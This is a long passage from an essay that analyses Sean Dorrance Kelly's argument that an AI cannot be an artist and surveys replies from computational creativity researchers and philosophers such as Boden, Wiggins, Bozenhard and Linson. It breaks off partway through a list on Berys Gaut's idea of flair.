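# Replies to Sean Dorrance Kelly's argument that an AI cannot be an artist

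## What did Kelly argue, and which of his premises can be disputed?

Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a machine could be creative, or could only produce things that would look creative if a person had made them. Researchers in computational creativity, the field that builds and studies programs whose behaviour people would call creative in a person, had worked on the question for decades. Deep learning (the training of large neural networks on examples) made it a public question in the 2010s, as programs began to produce convincing chorales and saleable pictures. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly flatly denied that any of this was art.

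Kelly is a professor and dean of arts and humanities at Harvard, and has a first degree in mathematics and computer science, according to Harvard's biographical page *Sean Kelly*. He wrote *All Things Shining* (2011), a bestseller about finding meaning in the Western classics, with Hubert Dreyfus, his teacher at Berkeley and a critic of early AI. He published his argument in MIT Technology Review on 21 February 2019, as *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist*.

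Kelly was arguing against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted an AI that could pass for an average educated person by 2029, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that mathematicians and philosophers might leave fundamental problems to their "superintelligent" successors. Kelly thinks both men assume that superhuman achievement is ordinary achievement with the computations run faster. He argues that no increase in speed would produce radical creativity, which changes the standards by which people judge work in a field. He holds that this differs in kind from skilled work within a style.

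### The argument in steps

Kelly does not number his premises. In order, they run like this:

1. **Acceptance premise.** An innovation counts as creative only if some community of practice eventually accepts it.
2. **Vision premise.** A radically creative work must be one that people can interpret as expressing a vision of what the world should be.
3. **Algorithm premise.** If people know that an output came from an arbitrary act or an algorithm, they cannot accept it as expressing such a vision.
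4. **Conclusion.** Only another human being can be a genuinely creative artist.

Kelly supports the acceptance premise with the example of a toddler at a piano, who may well play a sequence of notes that nobody has played before but is not creative for doing so. Acceptance can come late, as it did for Arnold Schoenberg. The essay opens with a concert he conducted in Vienna on 31 March 1913, which ended in a riot, yet his techniques were later used in film scores, Broadway musicals and jazz solos. The premise therefore allows for a genius whom contemporaries despise, as long as others eventually accept the work.

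Schoenberg is also Kelly's main example for the vision premise. He gave up conventional tonality and arranged the twelve notes of the scale so that none of them dominates, but Kelly argues that a new rule for ordering notes would not have been enough. Listeners could take the music as a new idea of what music is because they heard in it the spare, anti-traditional modernity then emerging in Vienna. Kelly contrasts this with programs that learn from Bach's chorales and write new ones good enough to fool experts. He calls this mimicry, the sort of thing an apprentice does. He allows that some experts might prefer the machine's chorales to Bach's own, but argues that they would still be judging by a standard that Bach's music had set.

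Kelly expects the complaint that he is asking for a mystical sense of social need, and he answers it with two restrictions. First, the vision premise applies only to creativity that breaks with tradition, so an average composer of operettas need not meet it. Second, the artist need not be conscious of responding to the times, as long as other people can interpret the work that way. The second restriction separates Kelly from the many philosophers who make conscious intention a condition of creativity. He looks instead at what an audience can reasonably see in the work, given what it knows about where the work came from.

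Kelly supports his premise about algorithms with the example of a monkey that happens to type out *Othello*. Nobody would call the monkey a great playwright, he argues, because any greatness in the text would be an accident. He thinks we may likewise find a machine's product great, but cannot take it as the expression of "a vision for human good" once we know how it came about.

Kelly puts "arbitrary act" and "algorithmic formalism" side by side, but his monkey example supports only his claim about arbitrary acts. For algorithms, he offers only a short remark that they can have moral implications without being moral agents. The monkey's keystrokes are arbitrary because nothing about the play explains why it hit one key rather than another. An algorithm's output need not be arbitrary in that way. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays an opening that experts had long dismissed, the reason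 is that such moves tend to win.

Kelly's later step from "no algorithm" to "only a human being" also has a gap, because it assumes that human beings do not themselves run on algorithms. Computationalism is the view that having a human mind means having a brain that follows some set of computational algorithms. If computationalism were true, the algorithm premise would disqualify Schoenberg as well as the machine. Kelly names this view and attributes it to Kurzweil's side, but he does not argue against it in the essay.

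Kelly treats the AI programs that artists already use as instruments. He compares them to Miles Davis's trumpet, which helped Davis realise his creativity but is not itself creative. The singer Taryn Southern released an album whose chords, melodies and percussion came from algorithms, but she wrote the lyrics and kept adjusting the instrumentation program until it gave her what she wanted. David Bowie did the reverse in the early 1990s, writing the music himself and using a Mac program to shuffle sentences into lyrics. The comparison fits both cases well because a person did the choosing. It is much less informative about a machine that alters its own rules of composition, which a trumpet cannot do. Kelly agrees that people could build such a machine.

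### Go, mathematics and physics

Music suits Kelly's argument because, unlike Go, it has no clear definition of winning. He grants that AlphaGo has a strong claim to have created a new way of playing Go, and that "in some important sense" it is creative. He quotes the professional Shi Yue, who said its games looked like games from the far future. But a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins, and neither the program nor anyone else can change that standard. That makes Go a "toy domain", a simplified case that shows little about art or politics, where people dispute the standard of success itself.

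Mathematics is harder for Kelly's argument to handle, since a proof seems to be right or wrong regardless of anyone's vision of the world. He begins with the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1976 in which a computer checked thousands of kinds of map, far too many for people to verify. Kelly considers this a boring task repeated an enormous number of times, and close to the opposite of creativity. He then imagines a machine that resolves an extremely important open problem on its own, and poses a dilemma.

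- **Mathematicians can understand the proof.** Experts go over it, find it correct and applaud. They might even consider the machine a creative mathematician. But the machine has not massively surpassed us, because we can follow what it did.
- **Mathematicians cannot understand the proof.** Then it is no proof. To prove something is to prove it to someone, and a valid proof has to be one that independent experts can understand and endorse. The machine has made no creative advance at all.

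Either way, no machine massively surpasses human beings in mathematical creativity. This conclusion is narrower than the one about art, because it rules out a machine whose genius we could not comprehend but allows for one that is creative at a human level, a possibility that the argument about Schoenberg was supposed to exclude for music.

The dilemma also depends on a particular sense of "massively surpass". Following a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Suppose a machine found more important theorems in a year than all mathematicians had found in a century, each with a proof that experts could read. This would fall under the understandable case, yet most people would still say that the machine had massively surpassed us. Kelly could reply by appealing to his claim that Srinivasa Ramanujan, Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck not only settled old hypotheses but also introduced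 new forms of reasoning and persuaded other mathematicians that these mattered. On this view, a machine with a clever proof of an old conjecture would be like AlphaGo, impressive but nothing like Schoenberg. But this reply repeats the argument from radical creativity, and the dilemma adds nothing to it.

Kelly makes a similar argument about physics. Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and others had written down the equations of special relativity before Albert Einstein, but Kelly says we credit Einstein because he understood what the equations meant and could convey it. A machine comparable to Einstein would have to persuade physicists of the worth of its ideas, and they would have to be able to take its proposals as attempts to communicate. If that happened, Kelly writes, we would be in the story of Pinocchio, where we would have to treat the machine as we treat a human being, with the same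 dignity and moral worth.

### What Kelly gives away, and what he keeps

Kelly's title rules out an AI artist, and the version on his own *Publications* page is stronger still, with an AI that "can never be an artist". The text is more careful. Kelly thinks it would be easy to build a machine that could invent a whole new way of making music, as far from present taste as Schoenberg was from the taste of 1913. He therefore accepts that machines can produce novelty, even novelty in the rules. He also allows that a machine that proved a major theorem might count as a creative mathematician. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would qualify as human for his purposes, though he points out that we already make such beings by having children. His argument is mainly about deep learning and its computational successors. He declines to argue about some future AI whose features nobody can describe,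 and calls such speculation mythmaking.

These concessions and the reference to Pinocchio change what Kelly's conclusion means. He allows that something built in a laboratory could one day deserve to be called an artist. But he claims that we would have to treat anything that deserved the name as one of us, and that no algorithm is on the way to that.

Kelly also adds a qualification that has shaped the whole dispute. He says that his claim "is not absolute", since it depends on the norms that a culture allows to govern it. People have credited lifeless totems with power and genius before, and they may come to credit machines with creativity. If they do, he writes, it will be because "we will have denigrated ourselves", not because machines have outstripped us.

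Kelly observes that many people have jobs in which they must follow a script when they talk, and spend their days on computerised forms and click-bait. He takes from the writer Brian Christian the thought that people are beginning to act more like machines. Kelly argues that a mathematics that accepted proofs nobody understood would continue this trend, by reducing one of the highest forms of human intelligence to a single bit of information, yes or no.

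Kelly's clause about denigration is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to refute him. He treats a community's acceptance as necessary for creativity but not sufficient, so he can say, without quite contradicting himself, that a community that accepts a machine as creative is mistaken. The only thing in the essay that could make it mistaken is the algorithm premise. If that premise holds, no number of enthusiastic listeners or buyers counts against Kelly, because he has already explained their enthusiasm as a symptom of denigration. If it fails, denigration is still a worry about the culture, possibly a good one, but no longer a reason to think that the listeners are wrong.

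### What he has said since

Kelly returned to the essay in a long 2021 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* and was more accommodating. He described art as a communicative act and gave the example of Igor Stravinsky. The *Rite of Spring* met with riots, and that way of composing now appears in Disney films. Fridman suggested that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, would be making art if it sacrificed a piece knowing what this would do to its opponent's nerves. Kelly said he thought they agreed. He said a community has to believe that someone's work "wasn't random" and that the artist was receptive to what needed saying before it can find a new and worthy way of seeing things in that work. A system that acted because it recognised what the situation called for would be socially embedded in the right way.

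Players can come to trust a game-playing program because a game has a finite range of possibilities and the program has mapped it. Kelly found it hard to see what would earn the same trust in music. He was speaking in a friendly conversation, and his remarks broadly fit the Pinocchio passage, but the emphasis is different. In 2019 he thought that knowing an algorithm had produced the work was enough to settle the matter, whereas here the obstacle is that we have no grounds to believe the system has recognised anything about us.

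Kelly has not developed that thought in print. *From Redemption to Proper Dignity* (2022), an essay for the magazine *The Philosopher*, treats the lives of artists as a clue to what human dignity might consist in in a technological age, but does not discuss AI art. The book meant to work this out, *The Proper Dignity of Human Being*, was still forthcoming in mid-2026, and his list of publications had nothing on AI and creativity after the 2021 interview.

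Kelly has come closest to restating the argument in a February 2025 letter to colleagues, *Dean Sean Kelly's message for the Winter Newsletter 2025*. He begins with Michel de Montaigne's stories of beaten warriors who beg for their lives. The same plea moves one victor to mercy and enrages another, and Kelly concludes that there is no algorithm for turning another person's heart. He then describes questioning Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, about Renaissance humanists and printers. He finds it pretty good on information, but writes that it "has no human perspective from which it is speaking", that it has no heart that could turn or be turned, and that "it is a tool".

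Kelly returns to the trumpet and makes a blunter claim than he did in 2019, when he asked what an audience could see in a work. He now says directly what the system lacks. Montaigne's warriors give this claim little support. They had no sure recipe either, yet some of them talked their way out alive, so the absence of a recipe cannot show that an algorithmic system would never move anyone. In his *2026 Summer Message from the Dean*, Kelly compares generative AI with Frankenstein's monster and the Satans of Dante and Milton, and asks what this "newest creation" will disclose about the people who made it. He does not address whether a machine can be an artist. On the public record, he has softened his conclusion once, in conversation, and never withdrawn it.

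Few critics reply to Kelly by name, and some wrote long before 2019. Researchers in computational creativity dispute the vision premise. Drawing mainly on Margaret Boden's account of Schoenberg, they argue that changing the rules of a style is already the radical part. Other critics, including some of the essay's first readers, dispute the algorithm premise and deny that running on an algorithm prevents anything from having or expressing a vision. A third group grants Kelly the acceptance premise but uses it against him. They point to audiences, buyers and, since the AI proofs of 2026, mathematicians who have accepted what machines made and do not seem to feel denigrated.

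## Could a machine change the rules of music as Schoenberg did?

Kelly concedes that a machine could change the rules of music. Margaret Boden, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist whose ideas underlie much of computational creativity, treated changing the rules as the deepest kind of creativity. If she was right, Kelly has conceded most of what matters. Boden set out her account in *The Creative Mind* (1990), nearly three decades before his essay.

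Boden counts an idea as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new to the person who has it or new in history, and she cares most about the personal sense, because she wants to explain how a mind arrives at something it did not have before. She distinguishes three ways of getting there:

- **Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does.
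- **Exploratory creativity** finds new works within a conceptual space, the set of works that the rules of a style allow. A program that writes new chorales in Bach's style is exploring.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules of the space, so that works become possible that were not possible before. One of Boden's favourite examples is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when chemists had thought only of chains.

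The computer scientist and music researcher Geraint Wiggins applied this scheme to Schoenberg nine years before Kelly used the example, in a comment on Boden's online essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). From Mozart to Wagner and Strauss, he wrote, Western music used more and more notes from outside the key, until tonality began to weaken. That changed the space too, but gradually and from within tonal music. Schoenberg's decision to abandon tonality was "considered, deliberate transformational creativity", aimed at overthrowing the accepted rules. Wiggins added that such a modernist step could probably only have happened in the 20th century, which is close to what Kelly says about Vienna. But Wiggins locates the creativity in the change of rules rather than, as Kelly does, in what listeners could hear in the result.

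### Searching for new rules

Critics had complained that Boden never explained how the parts of her theory fit together. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, supplied a formal version. He starts with a universe of all possible works, finished and unfinished, and adds three sets of rules:

- **R, the rules of the style**, select the works that belong to the conceptual space.
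- **T, the technique**, is a particular creator's method of searching for works. An expert organist and a struggling student may both know the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, but the organist can find a good harmonisation at sight.
- **E, the evaluation**, selects the works that are any good.

Transformation then turns out to be exploration one level up. Instead of searching through works, the creator searches through possible sets of rules.

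If the only rule for a twelve-note melody is that it must end on the home note, say C, then the first eleven notes are free and there are 12¹¹ possible melodies, about 743 billion, ignoring rhythm and octave. Dropping the rule frees the last note too, which gives 12¹², about 8.9 trillion. If each of the 12 notes must then appear exactly once, there are 12 choices for the first note, 11 for the second and so on, which makes 12! = 479,001,600 orderings. This space is about 1,550 times smaller than the original one, but eleven-twelfths of it is new, because about 439 million of the orderings end on a note other than C. Schoenberg took the first step around 1908, when he gave up the home key, and the second in the early 1920s, when he arrived at his twelve-note method, which uses such an ordering as the raw material for a whole piece.

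A program could take the same steps. Suppose it can switch four rules on or off: end on the home note, use only the seven notes of the scale, never repeat a note immediately, and use all twelve notes exactly once. That makes 2⁴ = 16 sets of rules. The program can work out that four of them allow no melodies, because they combine the seven-note rule with the twelve-note rule. But it can't work out by counting which of the other twelve would produce music worth hearing.

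Wiggins adds that a creator must be in some sense aware of its rules to transform them, since otherwise it could not search among the alternatives. He classes happy accidents separately, as serendipity. Kelly's monkey at the typewriter would therefore not count as transforming anything, whereas the program with four switches might, because it has a description of its own rules and uses it. Wiggins connects this condition with the self-awareness that people often say separates an artist from a craftsman. But that self-awareness seems much richer than a list of switches, and he does not show that the two are the same.

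### Who judges the new rules?

Wiggins's framework also gives a reason to doubt that changing the rules is what makes creativity radical. Changing them may add only one dull work to the space of possible works, while someone exploring the old space may find a masterpiece that nobody else could reach, so whether a change of rules matters depends on how the works are evaluated.

Wiggins says that people would normally have to value a transformation by the criteria they already had. Chemists did this with Kekulé's ring. It broke the rule about chains, but they judged it as they had judged the chains, by whether it explained their data. Wiggins's claim fits Schoenberg badly if Kelly is right that Schoenberg changed the criteria themselves. In Wiggins's notation, Kelly grants that a machine could change R, the rules, but denies that it could change E, the criteria. He wrote in MIT Technology Review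 that a machine cannot "bring about changes in our standards for judging the quality of music".

The framework has little to offer on this point. In 2006, Wiggins left the question of how new ideas change the evaluation to future work, and Wiggins and Forth (2018) did the same in *Computational Creativity and Live Algorithms*. His advice on unpopular work shows the difficulty. Wiggins calls a work that breaks the rules of its style an "aberration", a negative word he chose because the art world often meets such works with hostility. If the audience values none of a system's aberrations, he suggests changing its technique so that it stops producing them, which in Vienna in 1913 would have meant sending the machine back to tonality.

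The machine need not defer to that audience. Wiggins and Forth allow the evaluation to be the creator's own judgement, the combined judgement of others or an objective measure. One could then say that Schoenberg had his own evaluation, which other people later came to share. The framework does not explain how that happened, but nothing in it shows that a machine's music could not have the same effect. Kelly needs his premise about algorithms to show that it could not.

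Musicians who work closely with such programs disagree about what the programs can achieve. Wiggins and Forth report a 2010 survey of live coders, who write and alter music-generating programs on stage. Of those who replied, 40.7% thought code could already modify itself in an artistically valued way. But 34.6% thought no program would ever give a live-coding performance indistinguishable from a person's.

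### What AlphaGo changed

Go shows how a machine can affect human judgement in a field where nobody disputes what counts as success. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, choose its own move in the same position, and compared the chances of winning after the two moves. A move as good as KataGo's scored 100, and a move that left the player's chances three percentage points lower scored 97. They rated a game as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that nobody in the database had played before.

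Human Go play had improved comparatively little in 66 years. After AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017, the quality of play rose sharply and players began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

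The players did more than copy AI moves. About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between the 21st and 50th moves, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by the 21st, so players could have memorised little of it. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record and dated them just before AlphaGo, so that copying one would no longer count as original. The rise in novelty hardly changed. The study compares play before and after AlphaGo, so it cannot establish that the novelty caused the better play, and the researchers leave that open.

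Professional Go players apparently learned little from AlphaGo's victories, which showed them only its moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Their play improved meaningfully only after October 2017, when open-source programs such as Leela Zero began to show players the estimated chances of winning in each position and the program's planned replies to other moves.

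So a machine did change what experts regard as a good move. Lee said AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he had known were the right ones. Professionals knew an algorithm had found the new moves, but they still learned to value them once they could examine the reasons. In Boden's terms, however, AlphaGo was exploring, because the legal moves and the definition of winning did not change. Players could also check whether a strange opening won, while listeners have no such test for a strange piece of music, so Kelly's reservation about Go stands.

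### The artistic Turing test and its critics

Boden and Mark Bishop (2010) proposed letting ordinary people judge a program's work. They adapted Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the artistic version, someone looks at or listens to the work for about five minutes. The program passes if people cannot tell its work from a human's, if they see it as having as much aesthetic value, or both.

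The test suits exploratory creativity better than the kind that interests Kelly. A judge who holds the standards of the day is unlikely to recognise, in five minutes, someone who is about to change them, and many in Schoenberg's audience would have failed him. A pass would not count against Kelly's argument either, because he already accepts that a program can fool experts with imitation Bach.

Chiodo (2024), in *What AI “art” can teach us about art*, does not mention Kelly but argues that the test confuses the aesthetic with the artistic. If equal aesthetic value were enough, a perfect copy of Picasso's portrait *La Celestina* would be art in the same way as the original, and she thinks few people would accept that. This is a good objection to the test but not to Boden's definition of creativity, which a copy fails because it is not new.

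Chiodo's own example is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the French collective Obvious made with a neural network trained on 15,000 paintings from the 14th to the 19th centuries. She imagines asking why it has dark colours and soft edges. Edgar Allan Poe published an explanation of why he made *The Raven* melancholy and gave it the refrain "nevermore". Chiodo argues that unconscious reasons are still reasons, even for a writer like Jorge Luis Borges, who thought that writing was mysterious. For the portrait she finds only automated statistical correlations, which she calls random, partly because of the Greek roots of "automation". Calling them random goes too far. If the portrait is dark because the old paintings in the training set were dark, its darkness has an explanation, even though nobody had a reason for making it dark.

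Chiodo's better argument concerns what she calls "meta-sensemaking", the further meaning that a work has because a human being has lived, reflected on human existence and given that reflection a shape. Readers can turn to *The Raven* to understand grief because someone who knew grief wrote it. A sunset may also set them thinking about the passing of time, but they do not suppose that anyone is telling them something through it. Chiodo thinks *Edmond de Belamy* is like the sunset in this respect. Her requirement is stricter than Kelly's, because he asks only that people be able to interpret a work as expressing a vision. She relaxes it for Gustave Flaubert, who knew only through empathy what it was to be a woman when he wrote *Madame Bovary*. If empathy is enough, she needs to explain why no machine could have it. She says that processing correlations is not a way of experiencing anything,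 which is plausible but close to assuming the point in dispute.

In *Can Machines Be Artists?*, Still and d'Inverno (2019) object to judging artists by their products. The paper answered a journal's call for papers on the "machine artist" and appeared less than four weeks after Kelly's essay. They argue that we can speak of a machine artist only if we treat the artist's life as incidental, including the socialisation, hard work and single-mindedness. They prefer the view of the American philosopher John Dewey that creativity belongs to a whole person engaged in inquiry with the world, not to a brain that produces novel ideas. On this view, a search through sixteen sets of rules leaves out nearly everything that Schoenberg did.

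The Deweyan objection explains well why the program with four switches seems so unlike a composer. It is less useful for deciding whether a machine could change people's standards, since a work might do that whatever kind of life its maker had. The objection is also not specifically about algorithms, so someone who accepted Dewey's view could still ask whether a machine that spent years working among musicians, and changed in response to them, would have enough of a life to count as an artist.

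### Do Kelly and Boden mean the same thing?

Some of this disagreement may come from the word "creativity". *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production*, a philosophical paper that does not cite Kelly, argues that the word bundles together three concepts:

- **Institutional creativity** is whatever earns credit for novelty and value under the standards of a particular institution. The Vilcek Foundation rewards work that advances society, while the London Mathematical Society has awarded its Pólya Prize for mathematics with no known practical use.
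- **Generative creativity**, the scientific concept, is the ability to produce new thoughts from old ones.
- **Existential creativity** belongs to those who draw meaning or some similar benefit from creative work. The poet György Faludy said that he became a poet at the age of seven because he was afraid to die.

Whether machines are creative then has three answers, one for each kind of creativity. Image generators already have generative creativity, though they work differently from people. They lack existential creativity because, the paper assumes, machines have no existential lives. Whether they have institutional creativity depends on the institution. Photography faced similar doubts and now has its own museums, but *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* predicts that AI art will meet more resistance, because museums rely on the idea that what they show is scarce and takes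 mastery to make.

Boden's three kinds are mainly about generative creativity. Kelly's concept is harder to place. His demand for acceptance by a community sounds institutional, but he thinks a community can be wrong to accept a machine. His concern with meaning sounds existential, but the existential concept covers what makers get out of their work, while Kelly is interested in what audiences can find in it. So Boden and Kelly mean different things by creativity. A program that rewrote its rules of composition and found good music under the new ones would be transformational in Boden's sense, and Kelly could agree but still deny that it was an artist.

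According to *Creativity and AI* (2023), a reply to Boden, she described AI systems that meet her criteria but argued that "real" creativity involves autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness. The paper objects that this standard is anthropocentric because it builds a human conception of agency into the definition. Kelly requires less than Boden in one respect, since his artist need not be conscious of having a vision.

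## Does running on an algorithm rule out having a vision?

Kelly's case against machine artists depends on the algorithm premise, his claim that people who know a work came from an algorithm cannot accept it as expressing a vision. Website commenters, a blogger and a student were the first to attack it. They were not writing scholarship, but they found several weak points that philosophers have examined at greater length, mostly without mentioning Kelly.

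### The replies of 2019

On Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, one reader of the MIT Technology Review essay asked when a monkey that keeps writing great plays stops doing so by accident. A monkey picking at random among 26 letters and a space has about one chance in 2 × 10²⁴ of typing Othello's words "put out the light" at the first attempt. This supports the reader's point, since anyone who saw the monkey produce a second great play would stop believing in luck. Kelly could still reply that a reliable process need not express anything, just as a spider spins a good web every night without anyone taking it as a comment on the age.

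The same reader wondered whether people are just "unimaginably complex meat computers", and admitted that the question was unsettled. Another imagined Bob, who lives, makes art and later finds out that he is an AI, and asked whether his art would then stop being art. Kelly's premise concerns what people know, so an audience that saw a vision in Bob's paintings would have to stop seeing it when they learned he was an AI, although neither Bob nor the paintings had changed. Kelly could say, as he does of Pinocchio, that we would have to treat Bob as a human being. But then we could know that someone is an AI and still find a vision in his work. To avoid this, Kelly would have to deny that anyone like Bob could run on an algorithm, and he offers no argument for that.

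A third reader accused Kelly of begging the question by counting only human creativity as creativity. The accusation applies to his step from "no algorithm" to "only a human being", but not to his discussion of Schoenberg, which does not assume that artists must be human.

The most useful comment on the site distinguished algorithms from the computers that run them. The commenter wrote that algorithms are no more moral agents than books are, but that computers running algorithms can choose between alternatives. The commenter did not think computers were yet complex enough to deserve much blame for their choices. Kelly is right that algorithms are not moral agents, but it does not follow that whatever runs the algorithm cannot be an agent.

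SelfAwarePatterns' *AI and creativity* (2019), posted six days after Kelly's essay, was more sympathetic. The blogger agreed that AI has a serious handicap in art, because moving an audience often takes insight into the human condition, which draws on shared experience. Young artists struggle for the same reason. This explanation is better than Kelly's because it identifies something machines lack but might partly acquire. The blogger objected to Kelly's "always", and called his clause about denigration "a rationalized bias for human exceptionalism" that rules out counter-evidence in advance. The blogger also suggested that a mathematical proof no human could follow might still convince a community of other AIs, who could show its worth by using it to solve problems.

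In *Can Artificial Intelligence be Creative?*, a student poster from Kenyon College, Beatty (2019) ranked the essay among the best writing on the subject but attributed its flaws to Kelly's natural biases and "limited knowledge of the tech". The charge of ignorance is weak because Kelly trained in computer science. Kelly's premise also covers every algorithm, so no detail of deep learning would settle whether it is true.

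Mind Matters' *Creativity Does Not Follow Computational Rules* (2019) supports Kelly but offers no new argument. It reprints the passage about the monkey with approval and comments that people bored by formula writing and elevator music probably wouldn't fall for machine art anyway. The site belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, which promotes what it calls the "enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

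### Waterfalls and brains

The "meat computer" reply succeeds only if computationalism is true, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. *Algorithmic Creativity* (2019), a University of Southampton blog post published the month before Kelly's essay, grants that the brain is a causal system and that some of what it does, such as reasoning, is algorithmic. But the brain is also a dynamical system, with properties like heat and liquidity. These properties obey differential equations like those that describe a waterfall, and the brain does not produce them by following a procedure.

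A computer can solve the waterfall's equations as accurately as anyone likes without making anything wet, but when it simulates a pocket calculator, it really does add. The dispute therefore depends on whether having a vision is more like being wet or more like adding. If it is like being wet, Schoenberg could have a vision that no program could have, and Kelly can answer the objection that his premise disqualifies human beings. He would still need to show that the non-algorithmic part of the brain is the part that matters for art. His essay only says that we would need "new materials that are the basis of being human".

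### Following a rule and sharing a life

Bozenhard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, is the fullest scholarly treatment among the works that mention Kelly. He quotes Kelly in his introduction as an example of a "pervasive narrative" that machines cannot be creative. He then answers objections, mainly from followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, but two of these objections are closely relevant to the algorithm premise.

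One view is that machines cannot follow rules at all. Suppose a German tourist who knows no French repeats phrases he overheard in Paris and happens to combine two of them into something beautiful. His words conform to the rules of French, but he isn't following those rules, and nobody would call him creative. The Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker thinks every machine is in the tourist's position. In his view, a machine's causal links produce the right output, but the machine cannot justify what it does, correct its mistakes by appeal to the rule or teach the rule to anyone else.

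Bozenhard replies that people often cannot do these things either. Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how. A Beethoven who was blind and mute as well as deaf, but could still write notes, would be following the rules of music even though he couldn't explain anything. Rule-following doesn't require a particular experience either. Wittgenstein imagines someone who reads an unfamiliar text while a drug makes her feel that she is reciting it from memory, yet she is still reading. According to Bozenhard, she differs from the tourist because she can take part in the practice.

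The other objection is that machines cannot take part in human practices because they do not share the human form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the activities and customs that give words and rules their meaning. Bozenhard asks what all humans share. New Yorkers and an isolated people in the Amazon have very different customs, and some people have no wish to reproduce, or even to survive. Biology does not seem to separate forms of life either, since children raised by wolves have joined in some of what wolves do. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Bozenhard thinks the words of talking machines belong to human life in a way that a lion's roar does not, because people build these machines to talk to them and train them on human writing.

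Bozenhard replaces these tests with a practice-based account. A machine takes part in a practice if it reliably and autonomously makes contributions that make sense there, with enough flexibility to suit the situation. One lucky success is not enough, so Kelly's monkey does not qualify. On this account, autonomy does not require freedom from causes. We credit other people with autonomy by watching how they act, without inspecting their brains, and he wants us to judge machines the same way, one system and one practice at a time.

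Bozenhard's account works well against Hacker, who thinks a rule-following machine is conceptually impossible. It works less well against Kelly because of a distinction Bozenhard himself draws. Someone can know which moves matter within chess without knowing why chess matters in human life, and he argues that taking part requires only the first kind of knowledge. That may be enough to write a good chorale. But on Kelly's account, Schoenberg needed the second kind, because he found a way for music to address what Vienna needed.

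Bozenhard sets almost the same limits on current AI. He finds only "glimpses" of creativity in most systems, because they can join in a practice only partly. He makes an exception for AlphaGo, which he thinks changed Go radically. But he doubts that current machines can invent a new practice, because that requires asking the right questions and knowing what matters to people. He was judging GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, which are now several generations old. His method requires assessing each new system, which Kelly's premise would make unnecessary.

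### Interpreting a work whose maker is a machine

Kelly asks whether people can interpret a work as a response to its time. This test ought to be easier for machines to meet, since interpreters judge from the outside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this kind of interpretation. When we take what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as having beliefs and aims because this predicts its behaviour. A chess player does better against a program by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett holds that no deeper fact inside the head settles whether the aim is real. If a machine's music and conduct were just like Schoenberg's, we would seem to have the same grounds for finding a vision in both.

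In *Machine art or machine artists?*, a 2013 Oxford talk that predates Kelly's argument, Linson explains why art complicates this. He cites the philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined an exhibition of red squares that look exactly alike. One is a historical painting, one a psychological portrait, one a landscape, and one is not art at all. Only their origins distinguish them, so a viewer who ignores origins cannot know what there is to interpret.

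Linson's musical example starts from a joke of Dennett's. Suppose scholars discovered a work by Bach that opens with the tune of *Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer*. Bach could not have been alluding to the song, because nobody had written it yet. Suppose a crude robot that strings notes together at random produces the same tune today. We can tell from its design that it is not alluding to the song either. Linson concludes that we should interpret a work as an expression of its maker's life, using whatever we can find out about the maker's history and cognitive make-up. He calls this the expressive stance. If a novel moves us and we then learn that a very limited robot wrote it, we may still say that it moved us, but we can no longer say that the robot shared an idea about human experience.

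This supports part of Kelly's argument. Facts about how a work was made can properly change what we find in it, so an audience that hears a piece differently after learning who or what composed it is not merely prejudiced. Bozenhard argues against Ada Lovelace's complaint that machines only do what we order, on the grounds that the makers of learning systems often cannot predict what those systems will produce. Linson has an answer to this point too, which is that the designers still decided that the system was ready for the public. Linson therefore treats its works as theirs, made through a machine, and holds them responsible even for works they did not foresee.

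For Linson, whether a robot could be an artist depends on more than whether it runs on an algorithm. He asks whether the robot has a past, or whether someone switched it on this morning with invented childhood stories. He also asks whether it can have experiences, make judgements and reflect, or just looks up its answers in a table. In his view, a robot that had grown up among people and formed a conscience that guided its decisions about when a work was finished could be a machine artist. He thinks it would then be a person, which is close to Kelly's remark about Pinocchio.

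Linson drew on Hubert Dreyfus, Kelly's teacher, and made finer distinctions than Kelly did. The random tune generator and the robot with a past might both run on algorithms, but Linson interprets their works in opposite ways. If he is right, we can't tell whether a work expresses a vision just from knowing that an algorithm produced it. We would also need to know what sort of algorithm it was and what had happened to the system that ran it.

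### Is skill enough?

The philosopher Berys Gaut, writing before Kelly, reached a similar conclusion about machines from a definition of creativity. He requires originality, value and what he calls flair, all in the exercise of agency. Flair excludes four ways of making something:

- **Pure luck**, as when a painter knocks a pot of paint onto a canvas.
- **Mechanical search** through all the available combinations.
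- **Exact rule-following**, as in painting by numbers.
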